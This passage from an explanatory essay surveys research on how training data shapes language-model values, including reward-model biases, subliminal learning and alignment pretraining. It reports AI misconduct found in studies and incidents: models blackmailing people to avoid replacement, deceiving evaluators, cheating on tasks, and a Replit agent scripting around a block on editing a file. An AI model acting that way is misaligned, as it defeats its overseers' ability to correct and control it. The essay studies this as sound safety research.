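That tool is a reward model. People can't judge every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a second model to predict their judgements. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. Developers fit the scores to pairs of answers so that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B is

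P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The main model then learns to write answers that score well. In theory, the probability that it gives an answer y after this training is proportional to

p_base(y) × e^(β × r(y))

where p_base(y) is the probability before the training and β sets how strongly the scores count. Developers usually make the reward model by adapting an existing language model. A leaning in that language model can therefore enter twice, through p_base and through r. Suppose a base model is twice as likely to answer "freedom" as "love", and a reward model made from it scores "freedom" half a point higher. With β at 1, the trained model is 2 × e^0.5, or 3.3 times, as likely to say "freedom".

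Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models, some built from Meta's Llama models and the others from Google's Gemma models. They asked each one 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of them about the worst thing ever, and recorded its score for every token in its vocabulary. They then looked up the scores for words that psychologists had already sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern a person's own goals. Communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

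Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the models ranked words as answers for the worst thing ever. The differences were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists call a medium effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random score from the higher group will exceed one from the lower group about 61 per cent of the time.

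The ten highest-scoring words also show the difference. For Gemma-based models, an average of five were about communion (relationships) and none were about agency (freedom and opportunity). The Llama-based averages were 3.7 and 2.3, so both families favoured communion, but Llama-based models did so less strongly. On a second list of words, also scored as answers for the greatest thing ever, Llama-based models favoured authority and fairness, while Gemma-based models favoured care, loyalty and sanctity.

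Christian and colleagues found the same split between agency and communion in the language models themselves, including versions with no post-training. To compare two models word by word, they used the score

½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p and q are the probabilities that the two models give a word. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.4, the score is 0.35. If p is 0.0001 and q is 0.0004, the ratio is the same but the score is only 0.00035, so words that neither model would ever use hardly count. Across 21 pairings of chat models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, "freedom" always leaned towards Llama and "love" towards Gemma. The gap generally widened as the models grew.

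They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs of ranked answers, the gap narrowed only during about the first third of training and never closed. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data helped, but mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. The source of the pairs mattered little.

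Even that many pairs may not be enough for other models. Reward models made from Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma ones, and 100,000 pairs did not close the gap between Qwen and either of the others. Another team trained two reward models on over 630,000 pairs, and they still differed strikingly. That team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write, which may also preserve its leanings.

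The main tests used one-word answers, and the study can't identify which pretraining text caused the difference. Meta's and Google's models also differ in many ways besides their pretraining text. Neither leaning is a fault, and there is no sign that either company chose its model's leaning. But a developer who chooses a base model for its test scores also inherits its leanings, and may need a very large set of human judgements to weaken them.

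### A trait carried by numbers

The spreadsheet stories contained hints that an attentive reader could notice. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can also pass through data with no such hints, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A program discards any reply that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers. The researchers then fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists without mentioning cats. In some cases, the student names cats as its favourite animal far more often than it did before.

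The effect depends on the teacher and the student having the same base model. This is likely because, in two copies of one network, the same parameters affect both the choice of numbers and the choice of animal. By changing those parameters, training the student to match the teacher's numbers also changes its preference for cats. In a differently trained network, the same numbers would have no such connection to cats.

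Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect was strongest when this set was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the wording around the question. When the conversation opened with the same standard instruction as in training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training and 50.4 per cent after it. Without that instruction, the trained model mentioned them in 12.9 per cent.

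Developers train the whole model during pretraining, on text from many sources, so subliminal learning is probably a minor worry at that stage. It matters more when a company fine-tunes one of its models on the output of another built on the same base model. The original study found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works, so outsiders can't check whether those results have the same cause.

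### Why checking documents is not enough

Several teams found in 2026 that training data can pass a content screen and still shift a model's values. Better screening would help, but checking each document can't guarantee which values the model learns, because a document's effect depends on things outside it.

A model can learn something from a collection of documents that no single document reveals. Suppose each of 4,000 stories is 1 per cent more likely to come from a writer who despises some group than from one who doesn't. No judge could detect that in a single story. But if the stories are independent, together they favour the contemptuous writer by a factor of 1.01 to the power of 4,000, or about 10^17. A model that weighed the evidence perfectly would be practically certain of the writer's contempt. Real training only roughly resembles this kind of inference, and Marks and colleagues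 consider the strict version of the idea too strong.

The security-course control, when it worked, showed that framing matters too. Someone who inspected only the code would have accepted both datasets or rejected both, although one did much more harm. The effect also depends on which model is trained on the data. A list of numbers that is harmless to most models can change the preferences of a model that shares a base model with the one that generated the list.

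Ordinary tests can also miss the effects of small amounts of bad text. In another experiment from *Story Imprinting*, 100 of 6,000 stories contained a helper who began giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. After training on all 6,000, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations when the user was rude and in none when the user stayed polite, so a company that tested it only with polite users would have missed the problem.

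Developers can inspect the trained model as well as the data. When Wang and colleagues made 5 per cent of the training examples bad, the toxic persona feature was clearly more active, although the model still scored zero for misalignment on their test. Checking for this might give a company early warning, but the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. The check also comes after training has begun, when changing the data costs more.

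### Whose values?

An unsorted web archive is a biased sample of humanity. It leans towards English, and people who write little online have little influence on it. Sorting the archive replaces that bias with the sorter's own, as when OpenAI's GPT-3 filter favoured school newspapers from wealthier areas. Post-training adds other people's judgements. Ziems and colleagues point out that annotators put their own outlook into the data when they rank answers, but managers and clients often decide which values take priority. Most people whose posts are in the pretraining text don't know it, and most users have little say.

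Equal representation in training data wouldn't bring equal influence on a model. *Story Imprinting* used stories in which the helper had a university mug or sweatshirt. The university's name was filled in last, so the stories were otherwise the same. GPT-4.1 picked up the odd habits of helpers from places like Yale and MIT 49.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.7 per cent for helpers from less prestigious universities.

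Moral views transferred in the same way. In some stories, one character argued for protecting future generations and another for helping people alive today. The model gave future-focused answers 54.8 per cent of the time when the characters from elite universities held the first view, 21.1 per cent when they held the second, and 27.5 per cent when universities were assigned at random. The researchers think the model represents its assistant as similar to people from elite universities, though it may simply adopt views associated with prestige. Each story mentioned the university five to eight times, far more than ordinary writing would.

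In the largest recent comparison of finished models with people, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. It scored the models and about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on the same ten scales, which covered values such as tradition, power and self-direction. The two most distant countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even their closest country. About 92 per cent of the gap came from differences in average answers rather than in how much the answers varied.

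The models also clustered together, and the commercial ones clustered most tightly. Zhang and colleagues examined 21 of them more closely and found that 11 varied less in their answers than the people of any country did. The comparison is a little unfair, because one person asked repeatedly would also vary less than a whole country, but it is still relevant because one model may advise more people than live in most countries. Zhang and colleagues attribute the clustering to current alignment practices, but the distances alone can't show which stage of training produced it. A model's survey answers may also differ from what it does during a task.

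*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a developer can respond to disagreement about values. The model can present a range of reasonable views, let each user choose the values behind its answers, or follow one stated framework.

The case for plural values is that reasonable people disagree about religion, family and the duties of the state, and a model that always gives one answer could push millions of them in the same direction. Ordinary preference tuning doesn't preserve this variety, even when the judges are diverse. Suppose 60 per cent of them prefer answer A and 40 per cent prefer B. The reward model will score A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the main model was equally likely to give either answer before training and β is 10, it will give A 98 per cent of the time afterwards. Training has almost eliminated the answer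 that 40 per cent of the judges preferred, although nobody chose that outcome.

The case for one stated standard is that people can read it, object to it and test the model against it. Sencar and colleagues, mainly at Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar, show what it takes to turn such a standard into training data. Seven scholars spent about a year doing this for a framework of Islamic ethics. They asked several models questions, kept the questions that at least one model had answered unacceptably, and wrote or corrected the answers. This produced about 2,800 sample answers and 5,400 ranked pairs in Arabic and English.

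Experts then compared models on 150 new questions without knowing which was which. They preferred the model trained on the sample answers in 51.3 per cent of judgements and the ordinary model in 14.4 per cent, with no preference in the rest. Adding the ranked pairs did not improve results by a statistically significant amount, and general ability did not decline broadly. The result shows that a small team can move a model towards a written standard, but not that the model's users would choose that standard. Sencar and colleagues state that they were not trying to represent the opinions of Muslims in general.

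Under their framework, the model should also acknowledge legitimate disagreement between scholars, so a single standard can allow for several views. Conversely, a model that lets users choose its values still needs defaults for people who never change a setting, and limits on what anyone may choose. Somebody has to decide on those, and a written standard at least lets outsiders see the decisions. This is a reason to state the standard even if the developer wants its model to be pluralistic.

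## Does text about AI make models behave like the AIs described?

People have written a lot about AI, from stories of machines that turn on their makers to research papers on how a model might deceive its developers. If models learn characters from text, they may also learn from this writing what an AI is like. When a developer later tells a model that it is an AI assistant, the model could then behave like an AI character from science fiction.

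Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, drew attention to this danger in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025). The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis is that training a model on text about misbehaving AI systems makes it misbehave more than it otherwise would. A model's resemblance to a fictional AI isn't enough to prove this, because the model might have behaved the same way without that text.

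In one well-known test, a model faces replacement and can blackmail a person to prevent it. Claude models sometimes did so, and Anthropic later said it believed the source was internet text that portrays AI as "evil and interested in self-preservation", as The Next Web (2026) reported. Anthropic added that its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The internet-text explanation is plausible, but a model might also have learned from human blackmailers, or worked out that a threat would serve its goal. Turner himself has described self-fulfilling misalignment as still "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

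A proper test has to vary only the text about AI. In the Alignment Forum discussion of Turner's essay, one reader suggested fine-tuning a small model on gloomy writing about AI. Another participant, who replied that similar evidence already existed, was more interested in scattering such text through the pretraining data.

### Four models and 4,174 dilemmas

Cameron Tice of Geodesic Research and five colleagues carried out that test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They were trying to change what they call the alignment prior, which is the distribution of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when asked to act as a particular persona. Suppose a base model is told that it is an AI and picks the deceptive option in 45 of 100 dilemmas. On those dilemmas, its prior for the AI persona is 45 per cent misaligned. Its prior for a nurse persona might be quite different.

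The team trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. The models differed only in what they read about AI:

- One read ordinary text, with whatever it happened to contain about AI.
- One read text from which the team had removed most discussion of AI.
- One read ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AIs behaving badly.
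- One read ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AIs behaving well.

To remove text about AI, a program flagged documents containing terms such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" and "large language model". It also flagged any document that combined a word for an intelligent machine with a negative word like "kills" or "dangerous". This crude method removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data and 7.9 per cent of the midtraining data. One of the midtraining documents it removed was a news report on a public meeting about military ethics. The team replaced the removed text by repeating other documents.

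The test had 4,174 dilemmas, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them from texts about AI safety. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it faithful to the developers' goals or make it loyal to the AI's own goals and hide this from evaluators. The team asked each question in eight formats, with the options in both orders.

Articles, essays and podcasts supplied 2,671 of the dilemmas. For each of these, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chose well, and about as many in which it chose badly. The documents included news reports, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots, and made up about 1 per cent of the training text for the models that received them. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and the team generated no documents for them. The table shows how often each base model chose the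 misaligned option.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing text about AI. Doing both lowered the rate on article questions to 4 per cent, a small further improvement that required a lot of filtering. The model trained on text with no discussion of AI may have learned little about how an AI should behave. On personality tests, its answers as an AI were closer to random than those of the other models.

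The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Random answers would score 50 per cent, so the model trained on bad examples did no worse than chance. On the textbook questions, it did no worse than the ordinary model. The ordinary model's 45 per cent is slightly better than chance, so it isn't evidence of misalignment either.

A habit of choosing by position may also explain some of the gap between the ordinary and filtered models, but probably not all of it. The ordinary model had the strongest such habit, and a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50 per cent. With most question formats, the models picked the first option between 40 and 60 per cent of the time, which is what would happen if a model answered up to a fifth of the questions by position alone. If the filtered model had answered a fifth of the questions this way and the rest as before, its score would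 have risen from 31 to about 35 per cent.

Examples of AIs behaving badly had a clearer effect when Tice's team added them only in midtraining. The rate of misaligned answers then rose to 67 per cent on article questions and 60 per cent on textbook questions. A model can evidently learn to expect bad conduct from AIs, at least when the examples are concentrated near the end of its training.

The novel about a treacherous machine from the first section is very unlikely to make a measurable difference on its own, so a developer has little reason to drop it. The bad examples in pretraining came to about 5 billion tokens, as much text as 42,000 novels, and they raised the rate by six points on one set of questions and not at all on the other. The team also tried fiction with good role models, including a *Huckleberry Finn* in which an AI is a happy and steadfast companion. These stories improved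 the scores much less than the documents about specific dilemmas, perhaps because most of a novel is about other things.

### What survived post-training

Companies post-train base models before selling them, so the team gave all four models the same post-training and repeated the test. The post-training used 2.15 million sample conversations and about 270,000 ranked pairs of answers. The table gives the results on the article questions when the model was told to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The last three rows show finished models of similar size from other developers.

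| Model | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 28% |
| Bad examples added | 21% |
| Good examples added | 9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 13% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 8% |

Post-training narrowed the gap between the ordinary model and the one with good examples from 36 points to about 25, which is still large for models with identical post-training. The gap remained after another 728 million tokens of training on multiple-choice questions and Python code. An early draft of the study had reported that models drifted back towards their pretraining rates under such training, but the drift disappeared when the team used more data.

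The model trained on bad examples ended up better than the ordinary one, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a lot of bad behaviour may represent it more distinctly, making it easier to target in post-training. But this can't be a general rule, because the model trained on the bad examples only in midtraining finished at 42 per cent, worse than the ordinary one.

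OLMo 2 scored as well as the model with good examples, although its developers had not added these documents, so a model can reach a low score without them. The reason is unclear because the OLMo models also had different training text and more extensive post-training. Tice's team took its safety data from sources that deal mainly with toxic language and dangerous requests, but the test was about deception and power-seeking. Post-training that targeted those two problems might have closed much of the gap.

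The average score on seven tests of ability fell from 49 to 45 per cent when the documents with good examples were included throughout training, and to 47 per cent when they were added later. Most scores changed little, but those on easy science questions and everyday physical reasoning each fell by 11 points in the model trained on the documents throughout. The team trained only one model of each kind, so it couldn't tell how much of the change was due to chance. The documents were cheap, at about $500 per billion tokens.

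### OpenAI's replication

Two months after the first version of the study, Tomek Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI tried its documents on a much more capable model. Their paper, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, describes three copies of a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After pretraining, they trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of bad ones, and the third on neither.

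OpenAI then trained all three models with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. It left out safety training because that could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents. The three models ended up with similar abilities.

On Tice's own dilemmas, the model trained on good documents did best and the one trained on bad documents did worst, as expected. All three models chose the aligned option much more often than in the original study, and the differences between them were smaller. The differences were smaller still on the textbook questions, which are slightly less like the training documents.

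OpenAI then ran seven tests in which the models wrote free answers. One used real ChatGPT conversations that tend to draw out deception, and others involved blackmail or the chance to remove safety checks. The good and bad documents had similar effects on five of the seven tests. The exceptions were blackmail, where models trained on good documents did better, and difficult moral trade-offs in fields such as health and law, where models trained on bad documents did better. On every test, models trained on either kind of document did at least as well as the model trained on neither.

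The last group of tests evaluated the models as agents. Some gave them opportunities to break rules secretly, and others set programming tasks that could be completed only by cheating. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly. The model trained on good documents did best on tests of collusion and falsified logs but worst on a test that involved checking a long document.

The replication therefore confirms that such documents change a model's answers to similar questions, and casts doubt on whether they change much else. But OpenAI used only one set of documents, didn't mix in ordinary text, and may have used too few tokens (340 million). Adding the documents earlier, in pretraining, might also have had a more lasting effect.

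### The salience hypothesis

On most of OpenAI's free-answer tests, documents about good AIs and documents about bad AIs didn't push models in opposite directions, which they should have done if models simply imitate the AIs they read about. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document make alignment failures more prominent among the ideas the model uses. A model that has read many accounts of AIs deciding whether to deceive someone may have a clearer idea of deception, whatever the AIs decide. Later training can then use fewer examples to teach the model to prefer or avoid deception.

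This would explain why both kinds of document sometimes helped, and it fits two results from smaller models. After post-training, Tice's model trained with bad examples throughout pretraining behaved better than the ordinary one, and adding some 4chan posts made Li and colleagues' models easier to steer away from toxic language. In all these cases, a model needed to see some bad conduct to learn to avoid it.

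OpenAI has no good explanation for the better results from bad documents and offers salience only as a hypothesis. This hypothesis is hard to support because OpenAI's later training was on mathematics, code and reasoning, which contained no obvious lessons in honesty or restraint for the model to absorb faster. Even so, scores improved during reinforcement learning on every free-answer test except blackmail.

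Another possibility is that reading about AIs in contrived dilemmas teaches a model to recognise a test, and it then behaves well because it suspects that someone is watching. OpenAI raised this possibility but did not control for it. Researchers could investigate both ideas by training a model on documents that describe the same dilemmas but stop before the AI decides. If these helped as much as the complete stories, how the stories ended would hardly matter. A further test could then hide the signs of an evaluation to see whether the benefit remained.

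In their reply, Tice's team largely agreed that most of the effect seemed to come from making the relevant concepts salient, rather than from giving the model a persona with good traits. They pointed out that the multiple-choice effect had persisted through heavy reinforcement learning, that the model's abilities had not suffered, and that it had improved on a few agent tests close to the subjects of their documents. They had built the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question, and they expected better documents to have a larger effect. That may well be true, but the replication gives no direct evidence for it.

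### No protection against bad fine-tuning

Tice and colleagues tested whether a good alignment prior keeps a model well behaved when later training goes wrong. They fine-tuned all four of their models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice to induce emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on narrow bad examples. All four became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining mixture consistently did better than the others. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the model trained on good examples recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

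Kyle O'Brien, one of Tice's co-authors, thinks self-fulfilling misalignment is real but is unsure whether it is the most important risk. In a follow-up, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues invented a special token and used documents describing AIs that misbehave only when it is present. They included the token while fine-tuning a 120-billion-parameter model on harmful advice, then left it out when testing the model.

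Broad misalignment fell from 41 to 17 per cent, but the method did not work reliably on models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts resembling those used in the fine-tuning could bring the bad behaviour back. Fine-tuning with a plain instruction in the prompt to give harmful advice reduced broad misalignment about as much, without any special documents. Jose and Stastny (2026) likewise found in *Shallow Beliefs* that documents could change what a model said about cheating on tasks without preventing the wider misalignment that followed when it learned to cheat.

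### Is pretraining a minor influence?

AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has often heard that stories about dangerous AI may help to create it. Its response, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that pretraining influences a model's values much less than post-training does. The organisation has an interest in the question, since it writes such stories and Tice's team used *AI 2027* as a source for its dilemmas, but its arguments still deserve to be judged on their merits.

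Claude seems to share Anthropic's concern for altruism and animal rights, even though most people online care less about them and fictional robots usually have other interests. When Claude flatters users, the more likely cause is that post-training rewarded it. AI Futures Project expects reinforcement learning on hard tasks to matter increasingly, and to teach models to pursue success at the expense of other things. Its example is a Replit programming agent that edited a file against instructions. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate script to get around the block, then tried to persuade users to make the change.

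The post also discusses a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which Hu and colleagues trained one version of Claude on invented documents in which Claude often cheats to get a high score, and another on documents in which it never does. The first version cheated more. Every kind of post-training that addressed the model's conduct sharply reduced the cheating, although a slight difference between the versions remained in one condition. AI Futures Project thinks this is typical, and that such effects appear when the documents are very prominent and little later training works against them.

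Tice's results count against the strongest version of this view, because models given identical post-training still differed by about 25 points. They count less against a weaker version, because the post-training did not target the tested behaviour and included no reinforcement learning. OpenAI's results seem to support AI Futures Project, since additional reinforcement learning changed behaviour on free-answer and agent tests more than the documents did. But the model had no safety training, so the results don't show that good post-training overrides a bad prior. The documents may also have had little influence on agent tasks to begin with.

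In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a job in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI can either follow a charter of rules meant to share out the work fairly or pick the cheapest crew. They trained a model with 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of text about AIs that follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice. When the principles later led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

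The researchers repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones in which the cheapest crew won although the charter favoured another. The model then followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. In the reverse experiment, a model that had read about profit-seeking AIs chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time, down from 92 per cent. These results come from one invented job, usually with a single training run for each condition, and the researchers expect leading companies to have better methods than theirs.

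This strongly supports the claim that later training can override documents about AI. It also undermines one of AI Futures Project's own reasons for it. The organisation suggests that a training stage's share of influence on values should roughly match its share of compute, though it admits it has no formal argument for this. In this experiment, a tiny amount of later training outweighed 190 million tokens of documents because it showed the model directly what to do.

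AI Futures Project's conclusion is also about pretraining as a whole, while the document experiments test only the effect of writing about AI. The leanings towards "freedom" or "love" that Christian and colleagues traced to base models persisted through tens of thousands of human judgements, and nobody had put them there deliberately. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's post suggested a narrower role for pretraining, in which a model falls back on characters from its pretraining data when a situation is unlike anything in post-training. Anthropic's account of the blackmail fits this, since its post-training had apparently not changed that behaviour. OpenAI's agent tests fit it less well, because the models had no safety training and the documents still made little difference.

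AI Futures Project is surely right that one more story about the dangers of AI makes almost no difference. If the problem proved serious, developers could label or remove such text, or add a million stories about AIs that behave well, which would be far easier than persuading everyone to stop writing about the dangers.

### What a choice between two options can show

The dilemmas suited Tice's study because models with 6.9 billion parameters can't carry out long tasks with tools. A choice between two options is quick to score and allows a clean comparison between models that differ only in their training data. The scores also track misalignment, since they rose sharply after fine-tuning on harmful advice had made models misaligned.

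But the questions spell out the motive behind each option. In the successor dilemma, the bad option explicitly includes deceiving the evaluators. Tice's team found that GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1 per cent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 per cent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The team takes this as a sign that the questions are valid, because a capable model can tell which answer is bad. It also means that a model's score depends heavily on which character it thinks it should play, and that a capable model could score perfectly by knowing what its developers want to hear.

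The format can't show whether a model would notice the dilemma on its own during a programming job, when nobody has listed the options and the dishonest one is the quickest way to finish. The textbook questions also don't fully rule out the possibility that the documents taught the models to pass this particular test. They came from a different source, but the same model wrote them in the same form and on similar subjects.

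Baines and colleagues' charter experiment shows that what a model says can differ greatly from what it does. In conversation, the model that had switched to choosing the cheapest crew knew the charter and endorsed it about as often as the model that still followed it. In a version with written reasoning, a model used the charter to narrow down the candidates, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

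## Training on documents that set out values and the reasons for them

Unlike a story about a well-behaved AI, which shows what the AI did, a constitution sets out what an AI should do and why, so a model that has learned it might work out how to behave in situations that nobody described. But a constitution is one document, and training on it once among trillions of tokens will hardly change a model. Developers therefore use language models to write thousands of other texts based on it, and train on those.

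### From a constitution to training text

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic does this with Claude's constitution:

1. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts.
2. Claude divides each type into subtypes, for example a French podcast known for its doubts about AI progress. This produces several thousand subtypes.
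3. Claude writes several documents of each subtype, with the constitution to hand.
4. A fresh copy of Claude compares each draft with the constitution and rewrites it.
5. Anthropic trains a base model on the documents.
6. Anthropic fine-tunes the model on conversations.

The writing model's instructions call for some documents to criticise the constitution, because real commentary would. Documents must not invent facts about the wider world. They also must not quote Claude behaving badly, in case Claude learns that this is how it behaves. The writing model must avoid names such as Chen and Sarah, which it would otherwise overuse.

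Models remembered the constitution better from documents than from conversations with the same content. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, and that a model trained on conversations in which the assistant makes unfamiliar claims may instead learn that the assistant makes things up.

Anthropic produces sample conversations in much the same way. Claude takes a section of the constitution, invents a situation that would test it, and writes a message from a user in that situation. It revises the message to sound more like a real person, then answers it under instructions to follow the constitution. A fresh copy of Claude is given the relevant section and rewrites the answer. Anthropic removes the instructions before training, so that the model learns to answer this way without them.

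In one of these conversations, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automatic defences should go without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure and says the people responsible for the grid should decide. It asks why an automatic response cut off 47,000 customers in 2019, and suggests letting software take small, reversible steps by itself.

### Refusals and reasons

To measure the effect of such conversations, Kutasov and colleagues used three invented situations in which an AI can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22 per cent of the time on average before the team trained it on various sets of conversations.

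| Training conversations | Tokens | Misaligned conduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| AI in a similar situation behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| AI behaves well and reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewrite | about 3 million | 19% |

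Every answer in the second row shows an AI declining to do wrong in a situation much like the test, but training on these answers helped only a little. The same model produced the answers in the third row, but with instructions to think about its role and oppose deception. The difference in results remained when the team cut every set to 8,000 conversations.

Training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that resembled the test. The conversations are quite different from the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The model trained on them also did best on a broader automated assessment. Training on imitations of the test did not improve results on that assessment, and it is risky because it hides a symptom that developers use to find problems. Anthropic used such imitations to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hardly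 ever blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

The last row shows that rewriting the answers accounts for nearly all the benefit. Skipping the revision of the users' messages raised misconduct only to 2 per cent, which is within the margin of error. The unrevised answers can't have been very bad, because they came from a model instructed to follow the constitution.

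Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. This is plausible, but the rewritten answers probably also differed in length, tone and thoroughness, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the reasons. A better test would keep each answer's advice and style but replace its reasons with irrelevant ones.

Training on documents alone also helped. A large collection of constitution documents, with an emphasis on stories about admirable AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. None of the stories was designed around blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations. They narrated the AI's thoughts as it set boundaries or dealt with criticism of itself. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents cut misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The team isn't sure whether the psychological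 detail mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

### The same examples, different values

Examples of good behaviour usually fit more than one explanation. Someone who prefers cream cheese to Brie might want to save money, favour American products, or just like cream cheese. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used this ambiguity in *Model Spec Midtraining* to test what documents contribute. They wrote two model specs (another name for constitutions) with the same cheese preferences, one based on affordability and the other on support for America. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese.

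The first copy later preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both copies were trained on the same conversations, so the difference must have come from the documents. But the documents might have made the second copy more pro-American even without the conversations about cheese.

Baines and colleagues, who ran the trading-voyage experiment, checked this on six models. For each value, they measured how often a model expressed it with and without the documents, and with and without the cheese conversations. If T is that frequency, the combined effect is

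[T(documents, cheese) − T(no documents, cheese)] − [T(documents, no cheese) − T(no documents, no cheese)]

If the documents raise pro-American answers by 20 points in models trained on the cheese conversations and by 10 points in models that weren't, the combined effect is the difference, 10 points (0.10). A result near zero would mean the documents don't change what the model learns from the conversations.

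| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.04 | +0.16 |
| Gemma | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| OLMo | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Qwen | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.20 | +0.01 |
| Granite | +0.08 | +0.06 |

Six of the twelve effects were clearly positive, one was borderline and five were indistinguishable from zero. Baines and colleagues lacked some of the original data and trained each model once, while Li and colleagues averaged four runs. Even so, a developer couldn't rely on an effect that appears for one value but not another in the same model.

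The more practically important result held up better. Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation that explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on 41 million tokens of documents about the spec, then on ordinary conversations that reflected it. To test each model, they put it in charge of a company's email, let it discover that it might be replaced, and gave it a chance to prevent this by causing harm.

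| Training | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same conversations | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues took the document-trained models that Li's team had released and repeated only the later fine-tuning. They measured misconduct rates of 6 per cent for Qwen2.5 and 11 per cent for Qwen3. This independently confirms the fine-tuning and the scores, but not the training on documents. The advantage of training on documents may shrink when a developer has plenty of good conversations to train on. With up to 80,000 of them, Qwen3 came close to zero misconduct without any documents.

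Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing a spec. One version contained five bare rules, a second explained the values behind them, and a third was as long as the second but gave more detailed rules instead. Both longer versions led to better conduct than the bare rules. Explanations were better than extra rules at preventing a model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, this fell from 20 per cent of cases to 2 per cent with explanations and 12 per cent with extra rules.

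*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found no such benefit. The experiment trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on one of three constitutions with the same rules. The first gave no reasons, the second said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived them from American interests. For instance, the third said to avoid causing harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. The three sets of models behaved much alike. But America's lead in AI is a strange reason not to hurt people, and little in the model's earlier training data would support it. The result suggests that adding just any reason isn't enough, but it doesn't settle whether good reasons help.

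### Early or late

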